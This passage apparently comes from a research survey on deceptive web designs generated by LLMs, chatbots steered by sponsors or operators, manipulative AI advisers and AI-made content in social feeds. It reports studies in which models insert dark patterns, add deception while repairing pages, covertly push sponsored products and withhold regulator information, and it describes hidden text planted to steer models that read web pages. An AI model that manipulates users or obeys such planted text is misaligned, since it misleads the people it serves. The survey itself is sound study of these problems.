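In *Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) sent fixed prompts to the models instead of using participants. They started with 312 components, which are parts of a shop's website such as a search bar or a cart, and found deceptive designs in 37%. For the larger version, presented at the CHI conference in 2026, they had four models write 15 kinds of component six times under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,080 components. One set gave no goal, another stressed business interests such as larger orders and returning visitors, and the third stressed usability principles such as efficiency and clearly visible functions. Each model also had to explain its design choices.

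Three annotators compared the results with Gray's ontology. They found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of the components and two or more in 30.6%.

| Instructions | Components with a deceptive design | Deceptive designs in total |
|---|---|---|
| No goal | 52.5% | 294 |
| Business interests | 68.3% | 504 |
| Usability principles | 46.7% | 263 |

Business goals raised the share of deceptive components by 15.8 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. Most of the extra deceptive designs favoured some choices over others on the screen. The usability principles lowered the share by 5.8 points, which could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that such principles can even encourage deception, since a model told to make functions highly visible may give a sales banner vibrant gradient colours.

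The kind of component made the largest difference. All 72 banners for current deals contained a deceptive design, as did 96% of membership sign-ups and 82% of membership cancellation screens, compared with 7% of order tracking components and 6% of search panels. A deal banner is meant to make people buy, so a model can hardly write one without some form of pressure, whereas a search panel offers few opportunities for deception.

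Chen and colleagues also describe a pattern they call "no way back", in which the user can't undo a step or leave a screen. It is a form of obstruction, which they found mainly in carts and shipping forms. The smaller audit had already found 41 pop-ups and similar components without a close button, and three carts from which shoppers could neither remove an item nor return to the shop. When a model is asked for a single component, it may leave out the exit by accident, but the customer still can't get out.

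DeepSeek-V3 produced deceptive designs in 46.3% of its components, GPT-4.1 in 55.9%, Grok 3 Beta in 60.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 60.7%. Only DeepSeek's gaps with Grok and Gemini are clearly larger than chance. Grok and Gemini are reasoning models, and Chen and colleagues suggest that reasoning may make a model better at deception. But four models are too few to support that, especially since they also differ in training data and maker. All four date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may differ.

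### What the annotators counted as deceptive

The three annotators disagreed a lot at first and settled many cases by discussion. A pattern counted only if at least two of them had marked it. Their agreement eventually averaged 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. This is good agreement, but annotators can agree closely and still be applying too strict a rule.

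In the smaller audit, for example, one model wrote a product panel for a steel water bottle, with space for a picture, a price of $29.99 in red, and a description saying it kept drinks cold for 24 hours. The annotators marked the panel as deceptive because a red price can suggest a sale, but most shoppers would probably not feel misled.

Using colour for emphasis accounts for 226 of the 1,061 deceptive designs in the larger audit. Whether it deceives depends on what the user came to do. A bright "Keep Membership" button on a cancellation screen pulls people away from the choice they came to make, while a bright "Add to Cart" button on a product page mostly helps people find the button. The smaller audit's annotators put both uses of colour in the same category.

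Missing information accounts for another 114. Sign-up boxes that don't mention a privacy policy are a typical case. The model had been asked for one component, and the policy might be elsewhere on the finished site. But people need to know what will happen to their email address when they type it in, and an owner who pastes the box into her site unchanged does not tell them. It seems reasonable to call this a serious omission in the code, and deceptive only once the site is live without the information.

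These two categories strongly affect the headline figure. The audit found 603 components with at least one deceptive design. If each of the 340 doubtful designs were the only one in its component, removing them would leave 263 components, or 24% of those audited. The true effect is surely smaller, since many components had several designs. A strict reader could therefore put the share anywhere between about a quarter and a little over half.

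Chen and colleagues found many of the deceptive designs partly through the models' explanations, which described when a component would appear and what it was for. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations match the pages. The study gave 24 design tasks to five tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Vercel v0, at their default settings. About 25% of the design choices that the tools described were missing from the 120 resulting interfaces. Among choices about how the page should work, 34% were missing. Some of the behaviour that Chen and colleagues counted may also exist only in the explanations, particularly because their components were static, with no JavaScript, the code that makes a page respond to the user.

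The instructions may also have raised the rate of deceptive designs. In the smaller audit, the researchers told the models to make each component "closely resemble a real-world e-commerce website widget". If real shops use deceptive designs, a model that follows this instruction well will use them too.

### Prompts that ask for honest design

In a second study, Chen and colleagues tried three new sets of instructions. The first only told the model to avoid deceptive or manipulative patterns. The second listed six things the design should not do, such as hiding important information or making a task harder than necessary. The third listed twelve human values, including privacy, informed consent, autonomy and helping users feel calm and in control. They used these instructions with Gemini and DeepSeek on six components, generated 216 more components, and compared them with the matching ones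 from the first study.

| Instructions | Deceptive components, of 72 | From Gemini, of 36 | From DeepSeek, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal | 39 (54.2%) | 22 | 17 |
| Usability principles | 41 (56.9%) | 19 | 22 |
| Avoid deceptive patterns | 35 (48.6%) | 17 | 18 |
| Six things to avoid | 33 (45.8%) | 16 | 17 |
| Twelve human values | 28 (38.9%) | 11 | 17 |

The human values produced the largest drop, 15.3 points. Chen and colleagues think this is because the models turned the values into concrete choices. The models explained that they used a "View Details" button instead of "Buy Now" to support informed consent, and neutral colours and a less cluttered layout to promote calm. The list also covers more topics than the others. For example, it explicitly mentions privacy, which prompts the model to tell people how a site will use their data.

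The evidence for this ranking is weak. The differences among the five sets of instructions could be due to chance (p = 0.21, so differences at least this large would appear about one time in five if the instructions had no effect). The whole improvement came from Gemini, whose count halved, while DeepSeek's did not change. The models also produced about as many deceptive designs in total with the values as with the six prohibitions (45 against 44), but in fewer components.

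The new instructions mainly reduced visual steering and forced steps. Social engineering, which includes false urgency and claims of scarcity, stayed between 10 and 12 instances under all five sets of instructions. An owner who adds a line about honesty to her prompt may therefore get calmer colours and a privacy notice but still see the same "limited time" banner.

### Scoring the tools by their default output

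Since many owners will never add such a line, a tool's default output matters most. *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?* (Lin, 2026) proposes ranking coding tools by that output. Lin plans to generate 600 designs with tools such as Cursor, v0.dev and Framer AI, using neutral, business-minded, creative and openly manipulative prompts. Software would flag suspicious features, such as a "decline" button much smaller than "accept", and researchers would check them. Lin has published the method but no results.

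Each confirmed pattern would get a severity weight s, and f is the number of patterns at that level:

score = sum of (f × s)

The weight is 1 for emotional pressure such as a shaming refusal button, 3 for lost time or privacy, and 5 for direct financial or legal harm. Ten shaming buttons would count as much as two free trials that turn into paid subscriptions without notice. This weighting is more informative than a bare count, which treats a red price and a hidden charge as equal. However, the weights are judgment calls, and two tools could swap ranks if Lin chose 10 instead of 5 for the worst harms.

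The automatic first step could also miss many deceptive designs. It looks for low contrast, unequal buttons and words like "countdown", which don't reveal a missing privacy notice or cancellation link. Since people would check only what the software flagged, the ranking could favour tools that deceive by omission.

### Whether generated pages teach later models to deceive

Lin and others worry about a feedback loop. Models learn deceptive patterns from the web and write them into new pages, which people publish. Companies then collect those pages to train the next models. The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

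| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Shop sites contain deceptive patterns | Shown by the crawl of about 11,000 sites |
| Models learn the patterns from such sites | Likely, but these studies did not compare models trained with and without them |
| Models write the patterns into new pages | Shown by Krauß and colleagues and Chen and colleagues |
| People publish those pages | Plausible, since most participants liked their pages, but not counted |
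| Companies collect the pages as training data | Partly measurable, but not yet measured |
| Later models deceive more as a result | Not shown |

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What You See Is Not What AI Gets*, explain that the last two steps are hard to study because outsiders can't see what a company keeps in its training data. Researchers could publish harmless test pages on their own sites and check the server logs to see which crawlers (programs that collect web pages) fetched them. That would show that companies collect such pages, but not that they train on them or that their models change.

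Shi and colleagues worry mainly that people might start the loop on purpose, which they call "AI grooming". An attacker publishes pages on topics with little reliable content, so that crawlers and AI search tools are more likely to pick them up. The pages look ordinary to people but contain signals meant for software. In one example, the image of a cookie banner contains an invisible message that all cookies are strictly necessary.

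Even if every step in the table happens, the web becomes more deceptive only if generated pages are more deceptive than the pages they replace. If 20% of human-made shop pages and 20% of generated ones were deceptive, the loop would keep the problem going without making it worse. Comparing the 11.1% from the crawl with the 55.8% from Chen and colleagues' audit can't show whether generated pages are more deceptive, because the crawl counted whole sites and the audit counted single components, under different rules. Chen and colleagues did find that the models used social engineering less often than the human-made sites in the crawl and relied more on visual steering and forced steps.

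Deceptive designs may become more uniform. Imteyaz and colleagues found that different tools produced similar layouts for the same task. A bad default in a popular tool could therefore appear on thousands of sites, even if their owners never copied one another.

Companies could break the loop by filtering their training data. Mehta and colleagues built a small model for this that checks a page for 19 problems, including five dark patterns. They trained it on about 10,000 generated pages into which a larger model had inserted known faults. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed faults and false alarms, rose from 36% to 84%. A company could also use it to reward a coding model for writing better pages. But the researchers deliberately made the inserted faults clear, and subtler ones on real pages will probably be harder to catch.

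### Using a language model to remove the deception

GPT-4o, which wrote Krauß and colleagues' shoe shops, can also repair pages like them. In *Don’t Detect, Just Correct*, Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025) gave it the code of 26 pages they had made themselves, 22 deceptive and four fair, with the prompt "Make that less manipulative". They fed each result back with the same prompt, ten times, and repeated the whole process five times.

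Results were best after three rounds, when GPT-4o had removed the manipulation completely in 45% of cases and partly in another 24%. In 16% it had made the page much worse, for example by deleting a button customers needed or inventing facts. Further rounds brought little improvement and more damage. Some repairs also added new deception. For instance, GPT-4o would reword a refusal option that shamed users and then grey out one of the buttons. It reversed the meaning of one trick question, so that people who answered carefully would get the opposite of what they wanted. Only 44% of the fair pages went through three rounds without getting worse.

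The researchers then wrote a longer first prompt with 12 rules based on these mistakes. After three rounds, GPT-4o had removed the manipulation completely in 72% of cases and partly in 19%, and it broke the page in 3%. It still sometimes promised that customers could cancel a subscription at any time, which the shop had never offered. The improvement is large, but the researchers tested the new rules on the same 26 pages they had used to develop them, and only one researcher rated the results. They tried the method on only a few parts of real websites, copying the code in and out by hand.

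Chen and colleagues took the idea for their instruction to avoid deceptive patterns from the short prompt. Used while the model was writing the page, the instruction lowered the share of deceptive components by only 5.6 percentage points. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the pages and the scoring differ. Still, removing manipulation from a finished page may be easier for a model than avoiding it while pursuing other goals. If so, a company could have its tool revise each page before handing it over.

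A related system by Shi and colleagues detects privacy-related patterns and then applies a repair chosen for each kind. It fixed 89.7% of the patterns it correctly identified. The share of all patterns it fixes must be lower, because its detector misses some.

Rewriting a page also can't establish whether its claims are true. GPT-4o usually removed messages about limited time and high demand within two rounds, but it had only the page's code, so it would presumably also delete an honest notice that two concert tickets are left. Schäfer and colleagues left out most patterns that depend on more than wording and appearance. If a shop has no way to cancel online, a rewritten page can warn customers, but adding a "cancel" button wouldn't let them cancel.

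## Chatbots that serve a sponsor's or operator's interest

A shopper who looks closely at a deceptive checkout page can find the pre-ticked box. But if she asks a chatbot which tent to buy, she often can't tell whether a sponsor paid for the recommendation, or whether the operator, the company that runs the chatbot, instructed it to favour the company's own products.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a conflict of interest in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* in which two products are equally good, but the sponsored one costs more. The user would be better off hearing about the cheaper product, while the company earns money from the sponsored one. A shop assistant on commission has the same conflict, but most customers know that shop assistants want to sell things.

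### How an outside interest reaches the answer

The simplest way for an operator to make a chatbot serve its interests is to add an instruction to the system prompt. A line such as "recommend our own travel insurance first" takes effect in every conversation without any retraining. Users see only the reply, so they can't tell whether the insurance came first because it was the best.

A company can also sell space to advertisers. Users can see and ignore an advert in a labelled box beside the reply, much as they can on a search page. An advert inside the reply is harder to recognise because the model writes it in the same style as the rest. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), which looks for ways to fit adverts to a conversation without slowing the reply, notes that platforms must label adverts to comply with US rules. But a label on the sponsored product doesn't cover a sentence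 elsewhere in the reply that plays down a rival product.

Many chatbots base their answers on web pages or other documents that they retrieve. A sponsor can pay for a favourable review on such a page, or add text meant for the software to read, as in Shi and colleagues' example of a cookie banner with an invisible message. The user may get a link to the page, but the link doesn't show who paid for the content. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies servers that deliver adverts to software agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Someone who asks an agent to find a tent may never see the adverts that the agent read.

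Commercial bias is hardest for users to detect when it comes from training. El and Zou trained small models to write more successful sales pitches, and a company could similarly reward a model for recommendations that lead to purchases. The prompt would then contain no instruction to favour a product, and there would be no advert to label. A model may also favour a brand because its training text often praises that brand, and even the operator may not know. Some benchmarks test for this tendency, which they call "brand bias".

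### Hidden instructions on WhatsApp's help pages

On 8 October 2026, Redact, a company that sells software for deleting social media content in bulk, found instructions for an AI in the code of WhatsApp's help pages, where visitors couldn't see them. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, by Redact's founder (Saltman, 2026), reports that the company then read all 545 pages of the help centre and found 102 hidden blocks of text on 80 of them. WIRED reported the findings on 19 October. Most of the blocks were harmless, such as those explaining that refunds for WhatsApp Plus go through the app store, according to *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (KIberblick, 2026).

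One of the two exceptions concerned people who wanted to delete their account but had lost their phone or number. WhatsApp lets people delete an account only from inside the app, on their main phone and with a working number. The hidden note instructed the chatbot to explain that inactive accounts disappear after 120 days, or 365 days in the United States. The chatbot was not to recommend "contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority", or suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account manually. Yet WhatsApp tells people in its own privacy policy for Europe that they can complain to a regulator.

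The other note applied when a user mentioned a lawyer, a court or a lawsuit. It barred the chatbot from discussing WhatsApp's terms or referring to privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, even if the user brought them up. The chatbot could tell users to consult a qualified lawyer.

WhatsApp, which Meta owns, told WIRED that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug that has since been fixed. Saltman quotes the company as saying that it wants its support chatbots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". By 18 October the hidden text was gone from all 80 pages, though the Internet Archive's 9 October copy of the deletion page still contains it.

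The reply is a reasonable defence of much of the note about lawyers, since a chatbot that misreads a contract can do serious harm and the note did send people to someone qualified. But it is a poor defence of the note about deletion, because mentioning that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice, and leaving the regulator out makes waiting up to a year look like the only choice.

The notes show what WhatsApp told the chatbot, but not how the chatbot answered users or how many people got an incomplete answer. Removing the notes from the public pages doesn't prove that the chatbot stopped receiving them. Redact found them only because of the bug, and someone chatting with WhatsApp's support would have had no reason to suspect they existed.

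### Advertising in ChatGPT, Google's AI answers and Meta AI

Microsoft was showing adverts in its Copilot chatbot in 2024, and Google announced that October that its AI Overviews, the generated answers above search results, would carry them too. OpenAI said at the time that it had no current interest in putting adverts into ChatGPT, but Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* advised readers to take this "with a pinch of salt". OpenAI began testing adverts in the United States on 9 February 2026.

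According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, updated in October 2026, labelled adverts appear below replies on the Free and Go plans, separate from the text. OpenAI is also testing adverts that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. It does not show adverts to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18, or near conversations about health or politics.

ChatGPT's advertising system chooses an advert based on the current conversation, the advert and the page it links to, and hints supplied by the advertiser. If several adverts are eligible, their relevance and the advertisers' bids help decide which comes first. The system can also use past chats, ChatGPT's memory of the user and the user's reactions to earlier adverts, unless personalisation is off. Even then, the current conversation still influences the choice, and Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked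 from whatever they just asked about* reports that general location and device type remain in use. Advertisers don't receive the chats, only totals such as the number of views and clicks.

People on the Free plan can refuse all adverts, but they get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. This pressures them to accept adverts, but it isn't deceptive, because OpenAI openly describes the trade-off in the settings.

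OpenAI promises that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It says that the adverts run on separate systems, that advertisers can't alter or rank replies, and that ChatGPT can't see an advert unless the user shares it.

Revenue could still affect a chatbot's replies without advertisers influencing them directly. Conversations about holidays presumably attract more valuable adverts than conversations about long division. A company that kept whichever version of its model earned the most could end up with a chatbot that brings up shopping more often. OpenAI says it puts user trust ahead of revenue and doesn't optimise for time spent. There is no public evidence that revenue has affected replies in this way, but it would be hard for outsiders to detect.

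Google places adverts above and below AI Overviews and, in some countries, inside them, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). The adverts come from advertisers' existing search and shopping campaigns. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes that Google selects adverts using both the user's query and the generated answer. If someone asks why their kitchen is cold and the answer mentions draughty windows, an advert for windows could appear even though the user never mentioned windows.

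Meta announced in October 2025 that, from that December, it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalise the posts and adverts they see in its apps. Someone who chats about hiking may later see an advert for boots on Instagram. They can't tell from the advert's usual label that a conversation with a chatbot led to it.

Anthropic, by contrast, states that Claude will show no sponsored links beside conversations, that advertisers will not influence its replies, and that those replies will not include product placements users didn't ask for.

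### Adverts woven into replies

None of these companies, in describing their chatbot adverts, mentions letting advertisers pay to change the wording of a reply. Researchers have tested such adverts because they would be easy to build. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT. It sorted each request by topic, built a profile of the user from the conversation, picked a relevant product and prompted the model to work it into the reply.

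The researchers had 179 people use the chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and writing cover letters. Participants got no adverts, unlabelled adverts, or adverts with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply. Across the groups that got adverts, 67% to 88% of participants noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant said, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions."

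About half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it, and no more than four clicked it. Those who wanted to get rid of the adverts more often asked the chatbot to stop showing them. People rated replies with unlabelled adverts as more credible and helpful than replies with no adverts, perhaps because a named product makes advice sound more specific. Labels made the chatbot seem less trustworthy and more intrusive, and many participants called the practice manipulative once they knew about it.

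Each group had only about 30 people, since half of the participants used GPT-3.5 and half used GPT-4o. The chatbot also advertised whenever it could, almost eight times per conversation on average. A company that advertised less often might annoy people less and be harder to catch. Tang and colleagues measured what people thought of the chatbot, but not whether the adverts changed what people bought.

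### Steering people towards sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured people's choices. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, and the participants believed they would receive the one they picked. The software randomly selected one in five of the books it showed and secretly marked them as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

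| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and they account for most of the low scores. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but about 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

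Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no clear difference. A single instruction to persuade had a large effect, which was similar for all five models. A company that already runs a neutral shopping chatbot could therefore add such an instruction to its system prompt, and the page would look the same to customers.

The chatbots praised sponsored books more warmly and more often tied them to the reader's tastes. They added doubts and warnings to descriptions of the other books, or described those books in only a sentence or two. Both practices predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than any kind of praise did. Because the software had chosen the sponsored books at random, the extra warnings couldn't have reflected the books' quality. Outright false claims were rare, but they appeared about 3 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books.

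The chatbot's influence is hard to defend as ordinary persuasion. Readers could judge each statement about a book, but they couldn't judge the selection of statements because they didn't know it depended on a sponsorship. A literary critic might write the same warning out of sincere dislike for the book.

The warning and labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels are far from sufficient. That seems right, since more than half of the warned participants still chose a sponsored book, but the experiment can't show that labels have no effect. The researchers sized their groups to detect differences of about 10 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. They also tested the labelled chatbot about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants.

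After choosing, participants could swap their book for one dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the versions. This is weak evidence for the researchers' view that the persuasion produced genuine conviction, because most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book priced at $2.99 or more. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points among people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot and by 1.2 points among those who had used the search page. On balance, roughly one in seven of the people who had kept their book after talking to a persuasive chatbot changed their minds.

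Outside the laboratory, people spend their own money and can look up reviews, which the researchers asked participants not to do. Those differences would probably weaken the effect, especially for expensive purchases. But the effect could be stronger if sponsors promote products that suit the customer, rather than books chosen at random as in the experiment, or if people come to trust a chatbot they use every day.

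Companies have a reason to keep labels inconspicuous. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which disclosing an advert for a product users had asked about made them see the AI as less neutral and trust it less. An honest label may therefore reduce the trust that makes a company's recommendations valuable to sponsors.

### Advice from assistants with hidden aims

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 233 people received advice on money and personal conflicts from a randomly assigned assistant. The assistant was neutral, had a hidden aim, or had both a hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics. In the financial scenarios, about 60% of people with either manipulative assistant moved towards a harmful option, compared with 36% of those with the neutral one. In the scenarios about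 personal conflicts, the figures were about 42% and 13%. Adding the list of tactics had no measurable effect, so an operator may not need to know any psychology to misuse an assistant.

The trial was small, and participants had nothing to lose by choosing badly in an invented scenario. It is good evidence that a chatbot's hidden aim can change its advice enough to affect people's judgment, but it can't show how many people would make a harmful choice with their own savings or in a quarrel with a friend.

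*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that points out the manipulative tactics of an AI adviser with a hidden incentive. People who used the interface rated the adviser's good intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 for people who didn't. They also rated the advice as more biased.

At the end, the researchers told everyone about the hidden incentive. Participants who had been shown the tactics still rated the advice lower than the others did. Telling people afterwards that an adviser was biased therefore seems to affect their ratings of the advice less than showing them how it was biased. Trust in AI in general also fell in both groups, so one manipulative assistant can damage the reputation of honest ones.

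### Political persuasion and accuracy

A chatbot can change political opinions by giving people accurate information. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which Lin and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. If the facts are true and voters know which side the chatbot is arguing for, this is persuasion rather than manipulation, even if it changes many votes.

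*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments on what makes a chatbot more persuasive. In them, 19 language models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Further training for persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its prompt made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims.

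The researchers also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of these claims. Where training and prompting made the models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. An operator who wants a more persuasive chatbot may therefore get one that makes more false claims, as El and Zou found with sales pitches and campaign statements.

The link does not establish that false claims persuade better than true ones. A model that packs in as many claims as possible may run out of accurate ones and start making mistakes, while people are persuaded by how much evidence there seems to be. Either way, a user who changes her mind because of ten claims, three of them invented, has not had a fair chance to judge the case, and she is unlikely to check all ten.

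These experiments measured opinions after conversations that participants were paid to have. People who dislike a policy may never discuss it with a chatbot that supports it, or may stop reading early. A campaign's opponents can also run chatbots of their own. The size of the effect on an election is therefore much less certain than the size of the effect on survey answers.

### Google DeepMind's tests of harmful manipulation

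Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried to separate manipulation from other persuasion. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. The researchers prompted one version of the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear, guilt and false urgency. They gave another version the same kind of goal but instructed it not to deceive people or invent information. A comparison group read one-sided information on cards instead of using a chatbot.

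The researchers recorded whether people moved further towards the chatbot's side, switched to it from the other side, or acted on their view. People could act on a policy view by signing a petition or donating part of their bonus, and on an investment view by asking to see an adviser or staking a small bonus on their chosen funds. The funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

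| Topic | Where the chatbot had more effect than the cards | Added effect of manipulative instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Strengthening views, switching sides, signing a petition | None detected |
| Investments | Strengthening views, switching sides, staking a bonus | Views strengthened more often |
| Supplements | Switching sides, but only with manipulative instructions | More people switched sides |

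In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when its prompt asked for such tactics, compared with 8.8% when the prompt gave only the hidden goal. A goal alone can evidently produce some manipulation. But the model did not change more people's views on policy when prompted to use manipulative tactics than when given only the goal.

People were less likely to move towards the model's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, so those tactics may have backfired. They were more likely to do so when the model disparaged others or made them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. The model might also have appealed to fear mainly when someone was already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is.

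The comparison with the cards can't isolate the effect of manipulation, because a conversation differs from a set of cards in many ways. Akbulut and colleagues call manipulation "highly effective" in the investment studies, but also suggest that talking to the model helped people engage with the technical details. If so, some of the change came from better understanding. The comparison between the two prompts is a fairer test of what the manipulative tactics add, and it showed an effect on only a few outcomes.

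Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so a test in London or New York may reveal little about users in Delhi. The studies also covered only single text conversations with paid participants, who faced no real harm. A support chatbot has a different kind of influence over a customer who has lost her phone and doesn't know where else to get help. The WhatsApp note about deletion required only that the chatbot not mention the regulator. It did not call for appeals to fear or false claims, so counting manipulative phrases would not have revealed the omission.

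## Machine-made content and scam advertising in ranked feeds

On social media, outsiders supply the posts and adverts and software determines who sees them, whereas the operator of a shopping chatbot decides what it should promote. Generative AI lets these outsiders make posts for almost nothing, so they can upload hundreds and see which ones the feed spreads. Critics call the mass-produced, low-quality posts and adverts "AI slop". Much of it is harmless, but some presents invented people as real or offers nonexistent products for sale.

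### The generate-and-rank cycle

An operator uses generative AI to make many variants of a post. The platform's ranker shows them to some users, records how they respond, and shows the successful ones to more people. The operator and its rivals then copy the successful posts. Income from advertising, sales or fraud pays for the next batch.

Suppose a clip costs 50 cents to generate and the platform pays 20 cents per thousand views. An operator who uploads 100 clips spends $50. If 99 clips get 300 views each and one gets a million, the batch earns about $206. The ranker picks out the successful clip, so the operator doesn't have to predict which one it will be. If an animator made the clips for $100 each, the same batch would lose almost $9,800. *Why Slop Matters* (2026) argues that content need not be especially good or rewarding when it costs so little to produce. It adds that people want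 more niche content than human creators can afford to make, so some of this material meets a demand.

Science Feedback, a fact-checking site, found TikTok accounts of fake doctors with the same or similar profile pictures, names and video designs. It couldn't tell whether one person ran them, because such operators often copy each other's scripts or whole videos. Platforms can detect exact copies, but *The Synthetic Gap* (Jalali, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, describes networks that post unique, localised variations of the same content. These differ enough that the software that groups repeated videos misses them.

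Accounts that post machine-made content can earn money from the platform or from customers. TBIJ (2025), a British investigative newsroom, asked TikTok about accounts that posted racist AI-generated videos. TikTok removed 23 videos and said three of the accounts had made sales through its shopping service.

People in this cycle may not intend to deceive anyone. Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan, works full-time making AI-generated animal videos for children, and YouTube's software chooses which toddlers see them. She told Lajka, in the New York Times investigation *How generated AI videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed*, that she follows a model of children's television that has existed for years.

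### AI-generated images on Facebook

The best early evidence of the cycle comes from *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024), a study of 120 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Half of the Pages had more than 71,000 followers. One unlabelled AI-generated picture of a kitchen was among Facebook's 20 most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023, with 40 million views and 1.9 million reactions, comments and shares.

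The same captions appeared on Pages with no visible connection to each other. Posts with variants of "This is my first cake! will be glad for your marks" collected over a million interactions in about three months, and many users congratulated the nonexistent bakers. Another common caption, "Made it with my own hands", also appeared under an image of Jesus as a crab being worshipped by other crabs. That image got 209,000 interactions. Whoever posted it probably reused a successful caption without much thought about whether it fit the picture.

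Some Pages sent people to websites full of adverts through a link in the first comment. Others implied that they sold the cabin or carving in the picture, and apparently fake profiles then approached people who had commented. Of the 120 Pages, 46 had changed their names. One had belonged to a touring band with about 9,400 followers. After someone took it over, renamed it "Life Nature" and began posting AI images, it gained over 300,000 followers in a week, which suggests that many were fake.

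DiResta and Goldstein suspect that Facebook's ranking drove much of the genuine engagement with AI images. Posts from Pages that users didn't follow rose from 8% of Feed views in mid-2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023, as Facebook competed with TikTok. Several older Pages also switched from links to eye-catching AI images and posted more often. That would fit a cycle in which ranking rewards such images and Pages then post more of them, but outsiders can't see how Facebook scored the images. The researchers also chose Pages that posted a lot of AI images, so their figures don't show how common such images were on Facebook.

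### Automated accounts on TikTok

By 2025 operators were doing much the same with video. *Prompt, Upload, Repeat*, by AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates algorithms, describes "agentic AI accounts", which automate content creation and so can test a platform's algorithm quickly and repeatedly. The full report, *Agentic AI Accounts*, covers 354 of them on TikTok. They had published over 43,000 posts (about 120 per account), almost all AI-generated, and collected 4.5 billion views (about 105,000 per post). More than 65% of the accounts were created in early 2025.

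Nearly a third of the accounts, and half of the ten largest, posted content that sexualised women's bodies, including those of minors. Others posted fake medical advice, false news and racist material. The accounts may not have shared a political aim, since an operator might also produce this mix by copying whatever drew attention.

The researchers looked for accounts in TikTok's "For You" feed, so they mostly found ones that TikTok was already recommending. Accounts that uploaded hundreds of videos but got few views would be missing, and including them would lower the average number of views considerably.

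An earlier investigation, AI Forensics' *AI Generated Algorithmic Virality*, examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags, such as #health and #pope, on TikTok and Instagram in three European countries. It identified 153 automated accounts across the two platforms. Over 80% of the AI content in the results was photorealistic, so viewers could easily mistake it for footage of real people and events.

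### How much of a feed is AI-made

No platform publishes the share of AI-made posts in its recommendations. The 2026 estimates, mainly from companies with a commercial interest, vary widely.

| Source and period | Sample | Share judged AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| Kapwing, May 2026 | First 500 TikTok videos shown to one new account | 59% |
| Kapwing, late 2025 | First 500 YouTube Shorts shown to one new account | 21% |
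| GPTZero, July to October 2026 | Posts on five platforms in the feeds of people using its browser extension | 18% |

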